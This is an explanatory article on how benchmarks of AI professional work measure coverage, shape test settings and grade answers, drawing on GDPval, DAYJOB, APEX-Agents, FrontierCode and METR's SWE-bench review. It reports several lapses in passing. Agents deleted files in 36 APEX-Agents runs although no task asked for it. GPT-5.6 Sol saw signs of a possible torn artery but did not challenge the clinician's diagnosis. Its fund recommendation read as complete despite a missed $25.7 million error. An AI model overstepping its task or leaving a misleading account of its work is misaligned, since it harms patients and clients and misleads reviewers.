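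The five-prompt rule can also overstate coverage. One of the database's tasks for lawyers is writing and checking legal documents, including contracts, leases, wills and patent applications. Five prompts about contracts could make the whole task count as covered, even if no prompt involved a will or a patent application.

*AI Agents for Human Work* also finds that agent benchmarks focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other kinds of work. But coverage figures depend heavily on what the researchers count, as GDPval shows.

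| What is counted | GDPval's coverage | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational skills, Patwardhan and colleagues | 25 of 35 | 71.4% |
| General work activities, Patwardhan and colleagues | 26 of 41 | 63.4% |
| Digital subfields, Sun and colleagues | 16 of 55 | 29.1% |
| Occupational tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues | 208 of 1,470 | 14.15% |
| Occupational tasks, using Mercor's total | 208 of 18,797 | 1.1% |

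Both figures for occupational tasks use the same numerator, the 208 distinct tasks in the government database that match GDPval's 220 public tasks. (Mercor also found 208 covered occupations, but this is a coincidence.) Patwardhan and colleagues divide by 1,470, perhaps because they count only the tasks of the 44 occupations. Dividing by all 18,797 tasks in the database gives about 1%. The larger total is the right one for a claim about the whole economy, while a claim about the 44 occupations needs only their tasks.

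Broad categories produce high coverage because one test can count as covering a whole category. A single expense report might count as "processing information", an activity found in almost every office. DeepLearning.AI's article *toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study that found lower coverage for GDPval even with categories this broad, at 47.8% of work activities. All the benchmarks in that study together covered 56.5%, so the others added only 8.7 percentage points to GDPval's coverage.

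The government's task list is also incomplete. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from the list. A benchmark could cover every official task in an occupation and still miss things its workers do every week.

### Activities that benchmarks reach only by proxy

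Counting the occupations a benchmark covers can hide gaps within each one. A nurse inspects equipment, keeps records, teaches patients and coordinates care, but a benchmark that tests only record-keeping would still count as covering nursing. Labels such as "summarisation" are too narrow, because summarising a file is only a small part of, say, investigating a fraud. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose a level between occupations and these labels, the *work activity*, which is a kind of work that recurs across many occupations.

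The researchers derived their list of activities from O*NET's task statements for technical, analytical, managerial and other non-routine jobs. They removed manual, performing and routine clerical tasks, which left 12,464 statements. They selected 8,372 of these and rewrote them without reference to any profession, so that a doctor's and an engineer's version of the same activity would look alike. They then used software to group similar statements. A panel of experts merged the groups into 18 activities, and the researchers assigned all 12,464 statements to these activities.

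Analysis is the largest category, with 1,732 statements, followed by administration (1,517), design (992), inspection (963), troubleshooting (902), record-keeping (882), teaching (814) and carrying out procedures (735). The rest are representation (615), coordination (603), creative production (543), fabrication (505), appraisal (453), advising (403), investigation (377), emergency response (212), self-study (186) and rule enforcement (30). The counts measure how often an activity appears in job descriptions, not how much time people spend on it. They also understate clerical work, because the researchers screened out routine clerical tasks at the start.

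Hua and colleagues argue that benchmarks test many of these activities only through a *proxy*, a simpler task that stands in for the real one. For example, coordination means getting people who depend on each other to work together in limited time. Benchmarks usually replace it with scheduling or sending a request to the right department. Finding a free hour in five calendars is easier than persuading a reluctant surgeon to move an operation.

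Representation means speaking or acting for a client or an organisation. Benchmarks usually test it with a role-played conversation, often with a policy that the model must follow. The work is difficult for a union negotiator or a company's spokesperson because their words commit other people and have consequences after the conversation ends. A model can follow the policy throughout a role-played conversation without facing that difficulty.

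Investigation means working out what happened from the evidence. Benchmarks often test it by asking a model to find a document, answer a question about it or put events in order. A fraud investigator also has to decide which records to ask for, notice which are missing, and document the work so that someone else can check the conclusion.

Coordination, representation and investigation account for 1,595 of the 12,464 statements, or about 13%. GDPval's coverage of coordination and representation is especially limited because its makers excluded tasks that require communication between people. A GDPval task may test something else even when it comes from a job that involves a lot of this work. Hua and colleagues found that a task from a federal grants office mainly involved inspection and design.

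These omissions probably make scores overstate how well a model would do a whole job. A proxy keeps the part of an activity that fits in a file and leaves out much of the dealing with other people. Proxies are useful for finding faults, since a model that cannot find the right document is not going to complete an investigation. Passing a proxy is weaker evidence of how the model would do the whole activity, because it may still fail at the later steps.

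### How much each domain counts

Benchmarks that cover the same work can give it different weights. OpenAI used wages to decide which occupations to include in GDPval, but gave each one roughly the same number of tasks, and exactly five in the public set. Each occupation therefore makes up about 2.3% of the benchmark. General and operations managers earn about 16% of the total wages of the 44 occupations, while concierges earn 0.06%, but both have the same influence on an average over all tasks.

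Weighting occupations equally is a reasonable way to stop a few large ones from dominating a score. But a win-or-tie rate of 50% on an equally weighted benchmark does not mean that a model matches experts on half the work in those occupations, or on work that earns half their wages. For example, if the model does well on managers' tasks and badly on concierges', weighting by wages will raise its score.

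A calculation for GDPx illustrates the effect. At its launch, the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Suppose the overall score is a simple average of the 11 domains and the best model also scored zero in those two. Its domain scores then add up to 11 × 12 = 132. Dropping finance and law raises the average to 132 ÷ 9, or about 14.7%, even though the model's performance in the other nine domains is unchanged.

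The weights can also lower the score. If a bank's legal department were choosing a model and counted finance and law together as half of the total, the same results would average 7.3.

Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes stop models from attempting a task. They say that one could defend either ranking as correct. A company that needs help with biology should include the blocked tasks, since a model that will not do them is no use to it. Someone comparing what models can do has more reason to leave them out.

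Scores for the same domain can cover very different tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged about 50–55% on business and legal tasks. Later models scored almost nothing on GDPx's legal tasks, which are much harder and normally give no partial credit. Before using either result, a law firm would have to check which of the tasks its own lawyers do.

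## How the test setting differs from the workplace

Even if a benchmark consists entirely of the kind of contract a law firm handles, the firm still needs to know the conditions under which the model drafted them. A lawyer can search old files and reread a draft the next day before sending it, but a benchmark's makers decide in advance whether the model can do such things. These decisions make up the tested setting, which Hua and colleagues want makers to report under four headings: the materials the model receives, the tools it can use, its role (including what it may decide and what it must refer to someone else), and the stages of the work at which it starts and stops.

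The test setting limits what a score can show. If the benchmark's makers have picked out the relevant documents, a high score is weak evidence that the model could have found them. If the request specifies a two-page memo, the score is little evidence of whether the model would have identified that the client needed one.

### What benchmarks supply and what they remove

Most work benchmarks give the model the files it needs. Three-quarters of GDPval's public tasks come with one reference file or none, so the model rarely has to search a shared drive or work out which of two versions is current.

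Most benchmarks also state what to hand in. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mercor benchmark that covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a specified valuation model and the earnings from annual financials with a specified date. An analyst would often have to choose those two figures, which is harder than dividing one by the other.

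Test settings usually leave out the other people a professional works with. In the benchmark by Vidgen and colleagues, agents can read old messages, but nobody answers new ones, and every agent is told that it cannot ask for help or clarification. Vidgen and colleagues also surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spend 47.4% of their time on core activities such as research and modelling, and another 27.8% on messages and meetings.

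A model normally gets one attempt at a benchmark task, whereas at work a manager who dislikes a draft sends it back with comments. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of APEX-Agents tasks on an average run, but it passed 40.0% at least once in eight runs. A user who can tell a good version from a bad one could get some of that improvement by trying again.

Specialist software is often missing too. In Surge AI's DAYJOB, agents have a command line, a file editor and a task tracker. A fund administrator would look up a trade in the accounting system, but the agent has only the reports someone exported from it.

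Mistakes in a test have no later consequences. Agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs of APEX-Agents, although no task called for a deletion. The next run can start with a fresh copy of the files, whereas in an office somebody has to notice that a file is gone and find the backup.

Supplying the files and the format makes a task easier than it would be at work, but removing colleagues and second attempts makes it harder. The net effect on a score depends on the task. The best way to measure it is to change one part of the setting and keep the rest the same.

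### GDPval with shorter requests

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI shortened the requests in GDPval to an average of 42% of their original length, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. They removed guidance on where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting of the deliverable. GPT-5 then did the tasks from the shorter requests, and human experts graded its work.

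GPT-5 did worse, and the researchers report that it particularly struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public task set, so its win rates can't be compared directly with those in GDPval's main results.

The experiment is good evidence that detailed requests raised GPT-5's score, but much weaker evidence of how much they raise the scores of current models, because it tested only one model, from 2025. It also removed several kinds of help at once. The overall result does not separate serious mistakes, such as taking last year's figures from the wrong tab, from minor ones, such as picking a layout the grader dislikes.

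GPT-5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because graders may have compared its work with the task writers' original deliverables, as in the main benchmark. The task writers knew everything that the shorter requests left out.

### A condo sale with an unmentioned deadline

When Surge AI introduced DAYJOB's tax tasks in October 2026, it gave the example of a brief request from Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and plans to sell it. She asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual US rules, sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

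Suppose Anna had lived in the condo for many years before she left. If she sells in October 2026, the five-year period starts in October 2021, and she lived there for about 34 months of it. If she sells in January 2027, the total is about 31 months. Either date works, because she needs only 24. But each month of delay takes a month off the total, which falls to 24 around the end of August 2027. After that she could lose the exclusion.

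OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compared the two dates correctly, but none of its five attempts included the August 2027 deadline, while all five attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus did.

An expert could defend passing Astra's answer, because it was right about both dates Anna asked about, and the deadline won't matter if she closes on either one. But buyers pull out, and a failed January sale would leave her only about seven months to find another. She might well let the deadline pass, because her adviser had told her that the timing made no difference. Tax at 15% on a $250,000 gain would then come to $37,500.

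A careful tax partner would probably approve the calculation and add a sentence about the deadline before sending the advice to Anna. Adding it takes a minute, but the partner first has to notice that the deadline is missing. A reviewer who checks only what is written will miss the omission, because the text contains no errors.

A tidier request, in the style of GDPval, might have asked whether each date qualified and what the last safe date was. Astra had already applied the two-year rule correctly to two dates, so it would probably have worked out the third. Both models would then have passed, and the benchmark would have shown no difference between them on a point that one of them missed every time with the original request.

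This is a single case, which Surge AI chose to introduce its product. It does not show that Claude Opus 5.5 is a reliable tax adviser, since the model passes only 9.2% of attempts across all the tax tasks.

### Benchmarks that put context back

DAYJOB includes the brief requests and cluttered folders of real work, which most benchmarks remove. Some files are irrelevant, such as the maintenance and fire-drill records in the chart for one nursing-home task. Others are out of date. In one finance task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later chat message from the chief financial officer, which the agent receives only as a screenshot, raises it to 5.25%.

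The requests can also rest on a false premise. Finley and colleagues describe a clinician who wants a quick read of the lab results before discharging a patient on the steroid prednisone. The clinician's diagnosis is "textbook Bell's Palsy", a weakness of the face, but the chart also records slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol identified a possible vascular cause for facial weakness with neck pain. It then reasoned that it should not question the diagnosis unless necessary, and called the discharge reasonable. A Grok model given the same chart recommended keeping the patient for emergency evaluation and a scan of the blood vessels.

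GPT-5.6 Sol also attempted the fund-reporting task in which someone has entered a price in South African cents as rand. It found two smaller pricing errors, worth a net $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It missed the $25.7 million error, but someone who read only the recommendation would think it had done the task correctly.

APEX-Agents gives the agent a project's history to work from. Teams of professionals took roles such as partner and associate, with one person playing the customer, and spent five to ten days on an invented project. Their emails, chats, spreadsheets and drafts came to an average of 166 files for each of the 33 projects. Other experts then did 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, which is good evidence that the files are sufficient, and the makers corrected the minor faults found in 10% of those tasks. But the agent starts work after the team has left, and 422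 of the 480 tasks require it only to send a message, not to produce or edit a file.

The 91 tasks in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* belong to four projects that each last several weeks, and some requirements are scattered across the source files. But the agent does each task in a separate run, without its earlier submissions, so it never has to defend or withdraw a rash assumption it made earlier in the project, as an analyst would.

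Scores on these benchmarks are current as of late 2026. The APEX-Agents figure comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which uses a revised version of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Best model | Score | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB healthcare, September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | Attempts that meet every criterion |
| DAYJOB finance, September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.9% | Attempts that meet every criterion |
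| DAYJOB tax, October | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% | Attempts that meet at least 95% of the criteria |
| APEX-Agents 1.1, September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | Tasks passed |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1, December | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1811 | A rating relative to other models |

The gap between 24% and 75% may reflect differences in marking as well as DAYJOB's messier setting. Tasks in the original APEX-Agents had an average of four criteria. The median DAYJOB task has 47.5 in healthcare and 57.5 in finance, and a model must meet all of them to pass. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, Opus 5.5 would pass 62.4% of healthcare attempts and 58.3% of finance attempts, so much of the difficulty lies in meeting every criterion in the same attempt.

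Because the criteria have equal weight, relaxing the rule can let an agent pass despite a serious error. In the fund task, an agent could recommend sending the reports as soon as someone confirms the price's currency unit, before anyone corrects the position, and still pass at 95%.

The rise in APEX-Agents scores is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The best score in January was 24.0%, and models have improved a great deal since then, but Mercor has also revised the tasks. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard runs models at maximum reasoning effort and with the latest version of the software around the tasks, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from other set-ups.

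### Working out the supported claim

Hua and colleagues propose three steps to keep a benchmark's claims in line with its test setting. Its makers should first name the work activity they want to test, such as advising or inspection, rather than "law" or "summarisation". They should then describe the test setting, including anything they simplified. Finally, they should score the *work product*, which the researchers define as everything the next person needs to check, file or continue the work. This may include sources, assumptions and a record of changes as well as the text itself.

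For the last step, they suggest asking whether the result uses the right materials, stays within the assigned role, and gives the next person enough information to continue. Astra's answer to Anna does well on the first two but fails the third, because it leaves out the deadline, which Anna, as the next person, would need if her buyer withdrew.

The researchers tried the method on one task from each of three benchmarks. In the GDPval task, the model acts as a federal grants manager and must build a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is. Experts compare the tool with a human expert's version. The score supports the claim that the model can produce a specified compliance document from a fixed and detailed request. The benchmark does not test the tool in a grant review, where an official would have to use it on an actual applicant and defend the result at audit. GDPval has only five public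 tasks per occupation, so the score is also weak evidence about grants managers' work in general.

OfficeQA Pro asks questions about a large collection of US Treasury bulletins. In one example, the model has to find monthly defence spending for 1940 and 1953, adjust it for inflation using a consumer price index from another source, and round the result. A program checks only the final number, so a model could get full marks even if nobody could check how it reached the answer. An analyst's manager would expect to see the sources and the formula. The score therefore supports a claim about numerical analysis of Treasury records, but not a claim that the model can do an analyst's job.

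APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark, comes closer to scoring the whole product. Its example task is to write a script that uploads a file of users to a dated folder in a simulated version of Amazon's cloud storage. The tests check that the script runs and that the file appears in the right place with the right properties. Passing is evidence that a model can complete a specified integration task in the benchmark's environment. A company using the script would also want someone to review who has access to the data, plan how to undo the change, and watch for failures, which the task does not cover.

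Each of these interpretations is based on a single task, and other tasks in the same benchmarks may support somewhat different claims. Even so, each supported claim is much narrower than the phrase that would appear in a press release, such as "office work" or "software engineering".

### Rewriting a headline

In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) claims in a headline that AI now outperforms junior accountants. Barton describes an experiment in which Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants to do four simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark. Each task was part of a month-end close, in which accountants settle a company's books for the month. They had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and submit a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes.

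The evidence supports this headline: "On four well-defined month-end tasks, Claude Opus 5 made no errors that the marking caught in 20 attempts, while 12 accountants working alone and without AI averaged about 37%." The result is still striking, but the headline no longer makes a claim about accountants as a group, and it includes the small number of tasks and the fact that the accountants had no help.

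It also drops the word "junior". The accountants averaged about five and a half years of experience, which would have been enough to write tasks for GDPval.

Barton acknowledges that the tasks began as attempts to make models fail, so they contain hard-to-spot requirements that build on one another, and a single missed number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. Barton notes that this made the tasks harder and left out skills such as talking to clients and asking the right questions.

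At work, accountants have last month's file, a colleague who remembers why one supplier gets paid late, and a manager who reviews the result, so the 37% figure does not estimate how often they close the books correctly there. Removing this help can make a model look better compared with people, even if it makes the task harder for both, because people's performance may drop more when they have to work alone.

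### The case for a simpler setting

Benchmark makers have good reasons to simplify. Vidgen and colleagues turned off web search because the web changes, and the answer to a hard task might appear online a few months later. OfficeQA Pro's closed questions let anyone check a result without hiring an expert. Hua and colleagues criticise broad claims but defend benchmarks as public, repeatable evidence that people can consult before they put a system to work. Studies of AI in actual use are expensive, often private and hard to compare, and their results also depend on how well each organisation trained its staff and rearranged its work.

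The simpler setting can also lower a model's score. Companies that use a model every day learn to give it better instructions, which improve its work. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its deliverables into images and inspect them before submitting, its win rate on GDPval rose by 5 percentage points. A model at work may also have a client who answers questions and a colleague who notices that it used last year's figures. When a model tested alone fails a task because it lacks a fact, its score probably understates how well it would do in a good team.

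It is less clear that having people to consult would have prevented the failures in DAYJOB. GPT-5.6 Sol had the evidence against Bell's palsy and chose not to raise it, so being allowed to ask the clinician questions might not have helped. Astra would probably have told Anna the deadline had she asked what would happen if the sale fell through, but a client who knows to ask that has less need of an adviser. In both cases, a colleague would have helped only by spotting what the model did not.

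A benchmark could test this directly by letting agents ask questions and grading whether they ask the right ones. *TaxBench*, which Columbia University's DAPLab was still developing in July 2026, is meant to evaluate requests for missing information, among other things. Its developers will have to decide what the simulated client knows and how readily the client answers, and those choices will also be part of the test setting.

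## How the answers are graded

Benchmark makers grade a model's work in four ways. They ask experts to compare it with another deliverable without knowing who made which, they mark it against a rubric, they run automatic tests on it, or they use a *model judge*, a language model that grades other models' work. Many benchmarks combine these methods, and each method has its own typical error.

### Blind comparison by experts

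In GDPval, a grader from the relevant occupation reads the request and the reference files, ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables and explains the ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every public task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model would take about as many hours as a person works in a year, though graders who ranked several deliverables in one sitting would have needed less time.

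The advantage of this method is that nobody has to define good work beforehand. A sound technician can mark down a stage plot for a fault that no one thought to list. But graders differ in how much they think a fault matters.

The average agreement between two experts was 71%. To calculate agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracted the difference between the two scores from 1. Agreement was therefore 100% if both experts preferred the model's work, and 50% if one preferred it and the other called a tie.

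Whether 71% agreement is high depends on how often graders would agree by chance. Suppose experts prefer the human's work to a weak model's 80% of the time, with no ties. Two graders who picked the human's work at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²). If the model and the human were evenly matched, two graders picking at random would agree on only 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues did find the highest agreement on the weakest models, and lower agreement on the strongest, which interest most readers. They didn't correct for chance because they considered the usual statistics, such as kappa, less suited to ordered verdicts, although versions of kappa for ordered ratings exist. The 71% therefore probably overstates how reliable the graders are on weak models.

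The comparisons were also only partly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised a model could have favoured or penalised it because of its reputation.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, which meant following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares, which disappeared once the researchers gave it better instructions.

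A preference therefore measures what graders notice and how much they mind it. That is a fair test of a brochure but a worse test of an audit, because a grader who doesn't redo the sum may prefer a handsome spreadsheet with a wrong total to an ugly one with the right total. Visual faults are also easier to fix. Anyone can see a black square and delete it, but finding a wrong total may mean doing the calculation again. Where graders reward looks, the result probably overstates how useful the better-looking model is compared with the more accurate one.

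A preference also shows only which deliverable is better, not whether either is good. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. The remaining ratings, about 48%, were for work that was usable but weaker than the human's. Counting every loss as a failure therefore underestimates how much of GPT-5's work an office could have used.

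### Marking against a rubric

A rubric sets an absolute standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that call for one overall judgement, rubrics that score several qualities separately, and *atomic* rubrics, which divide the grading into yes-or-no questions. Benchmarks built from professional work mostly use atomic rubrics. Two lawyers will usually agree on whether a memo mentions the termination fee, even if they disagree on whether it is thorough.

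Artificial Analysis adjusts the rubric scores for length when it runs HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by writing more, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion.

In XpertBench, experts also give each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. One finance task asks for a comparison of two defence companies, including each company's ratio of new orders to sales, which the task treats as the main guide to future revenue. If the rubric gave those ratios a weight of 10 and had sixteen other criteria with a weight of 5 each, a report that got only the ratios wrong would score 80 out of 90, or 89%, even though a credit committee might well reject it.

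GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, is much stricter. Its 100 tasks are based on 4,592 pages of professional documents and graded on 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. Its main score is the *all-pass rate*, the share of tasks on which the answer meets every rubric criterion, so an answer that meets 12 of 13 criteria counts the same as one that meets none.

### Why the average and the all-pass rate diverge

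Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It meets 95% of the criteria on average, but its chance of meeting all 20 is only about 36% (0.95^20). With 55 criteria, that chance falls to 6%. A longer rubric can therefore lower the all-pass rate sharply even if the model's work is no worse.

Harvey's legal benchmark has rubrics of about that length. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) describes a task in which the agent reviews the contracts of a company being acquired for $458 million and writes a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the files, and the agent gets no partial credit.

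The table below compares the two measures, using Surge AI's results for GDP.pdf and results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) for Harvey's private legal tasks. The last column shows what the all-pass rate would be if each criterion were passed or failed independently, with 13 criteria per GDP.pdf task and 55 per legal task.

| Benchmark and model | Criteria met, on average | All-pass rate | All-pass rate if criteria were independent |
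|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf, GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 25% | 3% |
| GDP.pdf, Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.9% | 23% | 3% |
| Harvey's legal tasks, Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 13% |
| Harvey's legal tasks, Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 9% |
| Harvey's legal tasks, Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 8% |

Every model in the table completed far more tasks than it would have if it missed criteria independently of one another, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. A model that misreads a table in a long document will probably miss every criterion that depends on that table, but it can still meet all the criteria for another document. GPT-5.5 met every criterion in a quarter of its answers and an average of about 69% in the rest, which gives its overall average of 77%.

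Clustering also explains how models can rank differently on the two measures. Claude Opus 4.8 met slightly more GDP.pdf criteria than GPT-5.5 but completed fewer tasks. Muse Ember completed more legal tasks than Qwen 4 Max but met fewer criteria. These differences are small, and another run might reverse them. The GDP.pdf scores are from earlier models. Gemini 4 Neon now has the top all-pass rate in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, at 33.4%, although Artificial Analysis uses a different judge and prepares the documents differently.

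Gemini 4 Argon had an all-pass rate of 27% on legal tasks, but its failed deliverables still met about 95% of their criteria. A typical one missed about three points out of 55. The all-pass rate doesn't show whether those points concerned a missing heading or a clause that would let a major customer cancel its contract when the company is sold.

The all-pass rate is the better guide for a firm that wants to send out memos unread, because a partner can't tell in advance which memos have gaps. If a partner will read every memo, the average is more informative, though neither measure shows how hard the gaps are to spot. As a compromise, Artificial Analysis reports a near-pass rate, which allows one or two missed criteria. It uses a number rather than a percentage because the legal rubrics range from 44 to 90 criteria, so a 5% allowance would permit more misses on some tasks than on others.

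### Errors that nobody listed

A rubric lists what good work should contain and perhaps a few mistakes that seem likely, but it can't list every false statement a model might make. A memo on the $458 million deal could identify all nine planted issues, meet all 57 criteria and get full marks, even if it also warned the board about a consent requirement that appears in none of the contracts. The board might then spend a week seeking a consent it doesn't need.

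A grader often cannot detect an invented figure in an answer. In Artificial Analysis' version of GDP.pdf, the judge receives the request, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document. If no criterion mentions the figure, the judge has nothing to check it against.

Artificial Analysis and Harvey addressed this problem in version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' implementation of the legal benchmark. Harvey had found that when human experts chose between two otherwise comprehensive responses, invented statements were one of the main factors in their choice. Now one model lists the statements in each deliverable that contradict the source documents, cite something that isn't in them, or make a specific claim about the matter that nothing in the files supports. Another model then checks each finding against the same files and upholds it, dismisses it or merges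 it with another. If any serious invention remains, the task scores zero, regardless of how well the deliverable did on the rubric.

This check covers the facts of the matter but not the law, so a memo that cites a nonexistent court case can still pass. A single mistaken flag can also make a perfect memo fail. Artificial Analysis tells the second model to dismiss doubtful flags, so the check probably misses inventions more often than it flags accurate statements. The rule that one flag fails a memo is specific to Artificial Analysis's version. Vals AI follows Harvey's own marking protocol, under which a task passes if it meets every criterion.

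### Automatic tests

Some work can be graded without anyone's opinion. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark of data-analysis questions in which a program compares the model's number with the correct one. If the program doesn't pass an answer, a model judge grades it, since a correct answer may be in a form that the program doesn't recognise.

Software is the best-known case. In SWE-bench Verified, a program runs tests on the model's repair to check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works. Tests like these take few resources to run and grade every model the same way. But they check only what the code does, and only in the cases they cover. They don't check whether a *maintainer*, someone who decides which changes go into a project, could read the code and alter it later.

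METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much this matters in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

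Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate, for example, becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not properly fix the fault. The last two problems are more serious for the benchmark because the tests were supposed to catch them.

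The tests rarely made the opposite error of rejecting a valid repair. Among the changes that had failed, METR found this error for only one fault out of 27, so nearly all the tests' errors in this study favoured the models.

The study put the models at a disadvantage by giving each only one attempt, while the people whose code set the 68% standard had normally been able to revise it after comments. It also helped the models, because the maintainers knew that the changes had passed automatic tests and agreed to ignore the lack of new tests. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems.

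The models are also old, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year behind the current ones. Its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so the gap between test scores and acceptance may well have narrowed since. METR found signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The study is strong evidence that passing these tests was different from writing code that a project would accept, but weak evidence about the size of the gap today.

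### Testing for a maintainer's approval

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around a maintainer's decision whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and lesser criteria such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. This prevents an answer from failing on the main point and still scoring 89%, as can happen with a simple weighted average.

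Several of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. Another checks that the agent hasn't changed files it had no reason to touch. A third uses a model to adapt the benchmark's tests to the agent's solution, so that a correct repair doesn't fail just because the agent named a function differently. This makes the grading fairer, but the model might adapt a test until faulty code passes.

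The maintainers also tested their own grading. Each tried to get a deliberately wrong solution to pass, then wrote a correct solution unlike the official one to see if it would fail. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, an earlier benchmark, though this is Cognition's own comparison. The procedure is sensible, and makers of legal and financial rubrics could copy it.

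A single flaw can bring a change's score to zero, even if users can't see it. One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the others the old way. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the change scored zero.

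The objection is reasonable, but so is the reply that in an actual review the maintainer would leave a one-line comment and get a corrected version a few minutes later. SWE-bench's tests would probably overstate how useful this change was, and FrontierCode's score of zero understates it.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Those scores are now out of date, and version 2.0 has 132 tasks. Both versions use criteria that maintainers wrote beforehand to predict whether a maintainer would merge a model's code, without having a maintainer read it. They can therefore miss a fault that none of the maintainers foresaw. METR's reviewers could object to anything, but using them in a benchmark would mean hiring them again for every new model.

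### Model judges

The same cost problem explains why models apply nearly all the rubrics described above. Vals AI tested 44 models on 120 legal tasks with about 55 criteria each, so each of its two judges had to give nearly 300,000 verdicts. Hiring lawyers to do that would cost more than any benchmark maker is going to pay.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to build an automated judge for GDPval that compares two deliverables, as the experts do. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The judge had no internet access, could run only Python, and handled sounds other than speech poorly, so OpenAI left out 12 of the 220 public tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the judge a full substitute.

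ByteDance tried to make its XpertBench judge grade more like an expert by giving it an expert-marked example for each task. Experts first marked GPT-5's answer to the task against the rubric and explained every verdict. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is given that marked answer when it grades another model's answer to the same task. The example shows how strictly an expert applied each criterion, for instance whether a rough estimate counted as a calculation. Because experts have to mark an answer to every task, ByteDance reports results on only 245 of its 1,346 tasks. The judge may also be too harsh on answers that take a different approach from the example.

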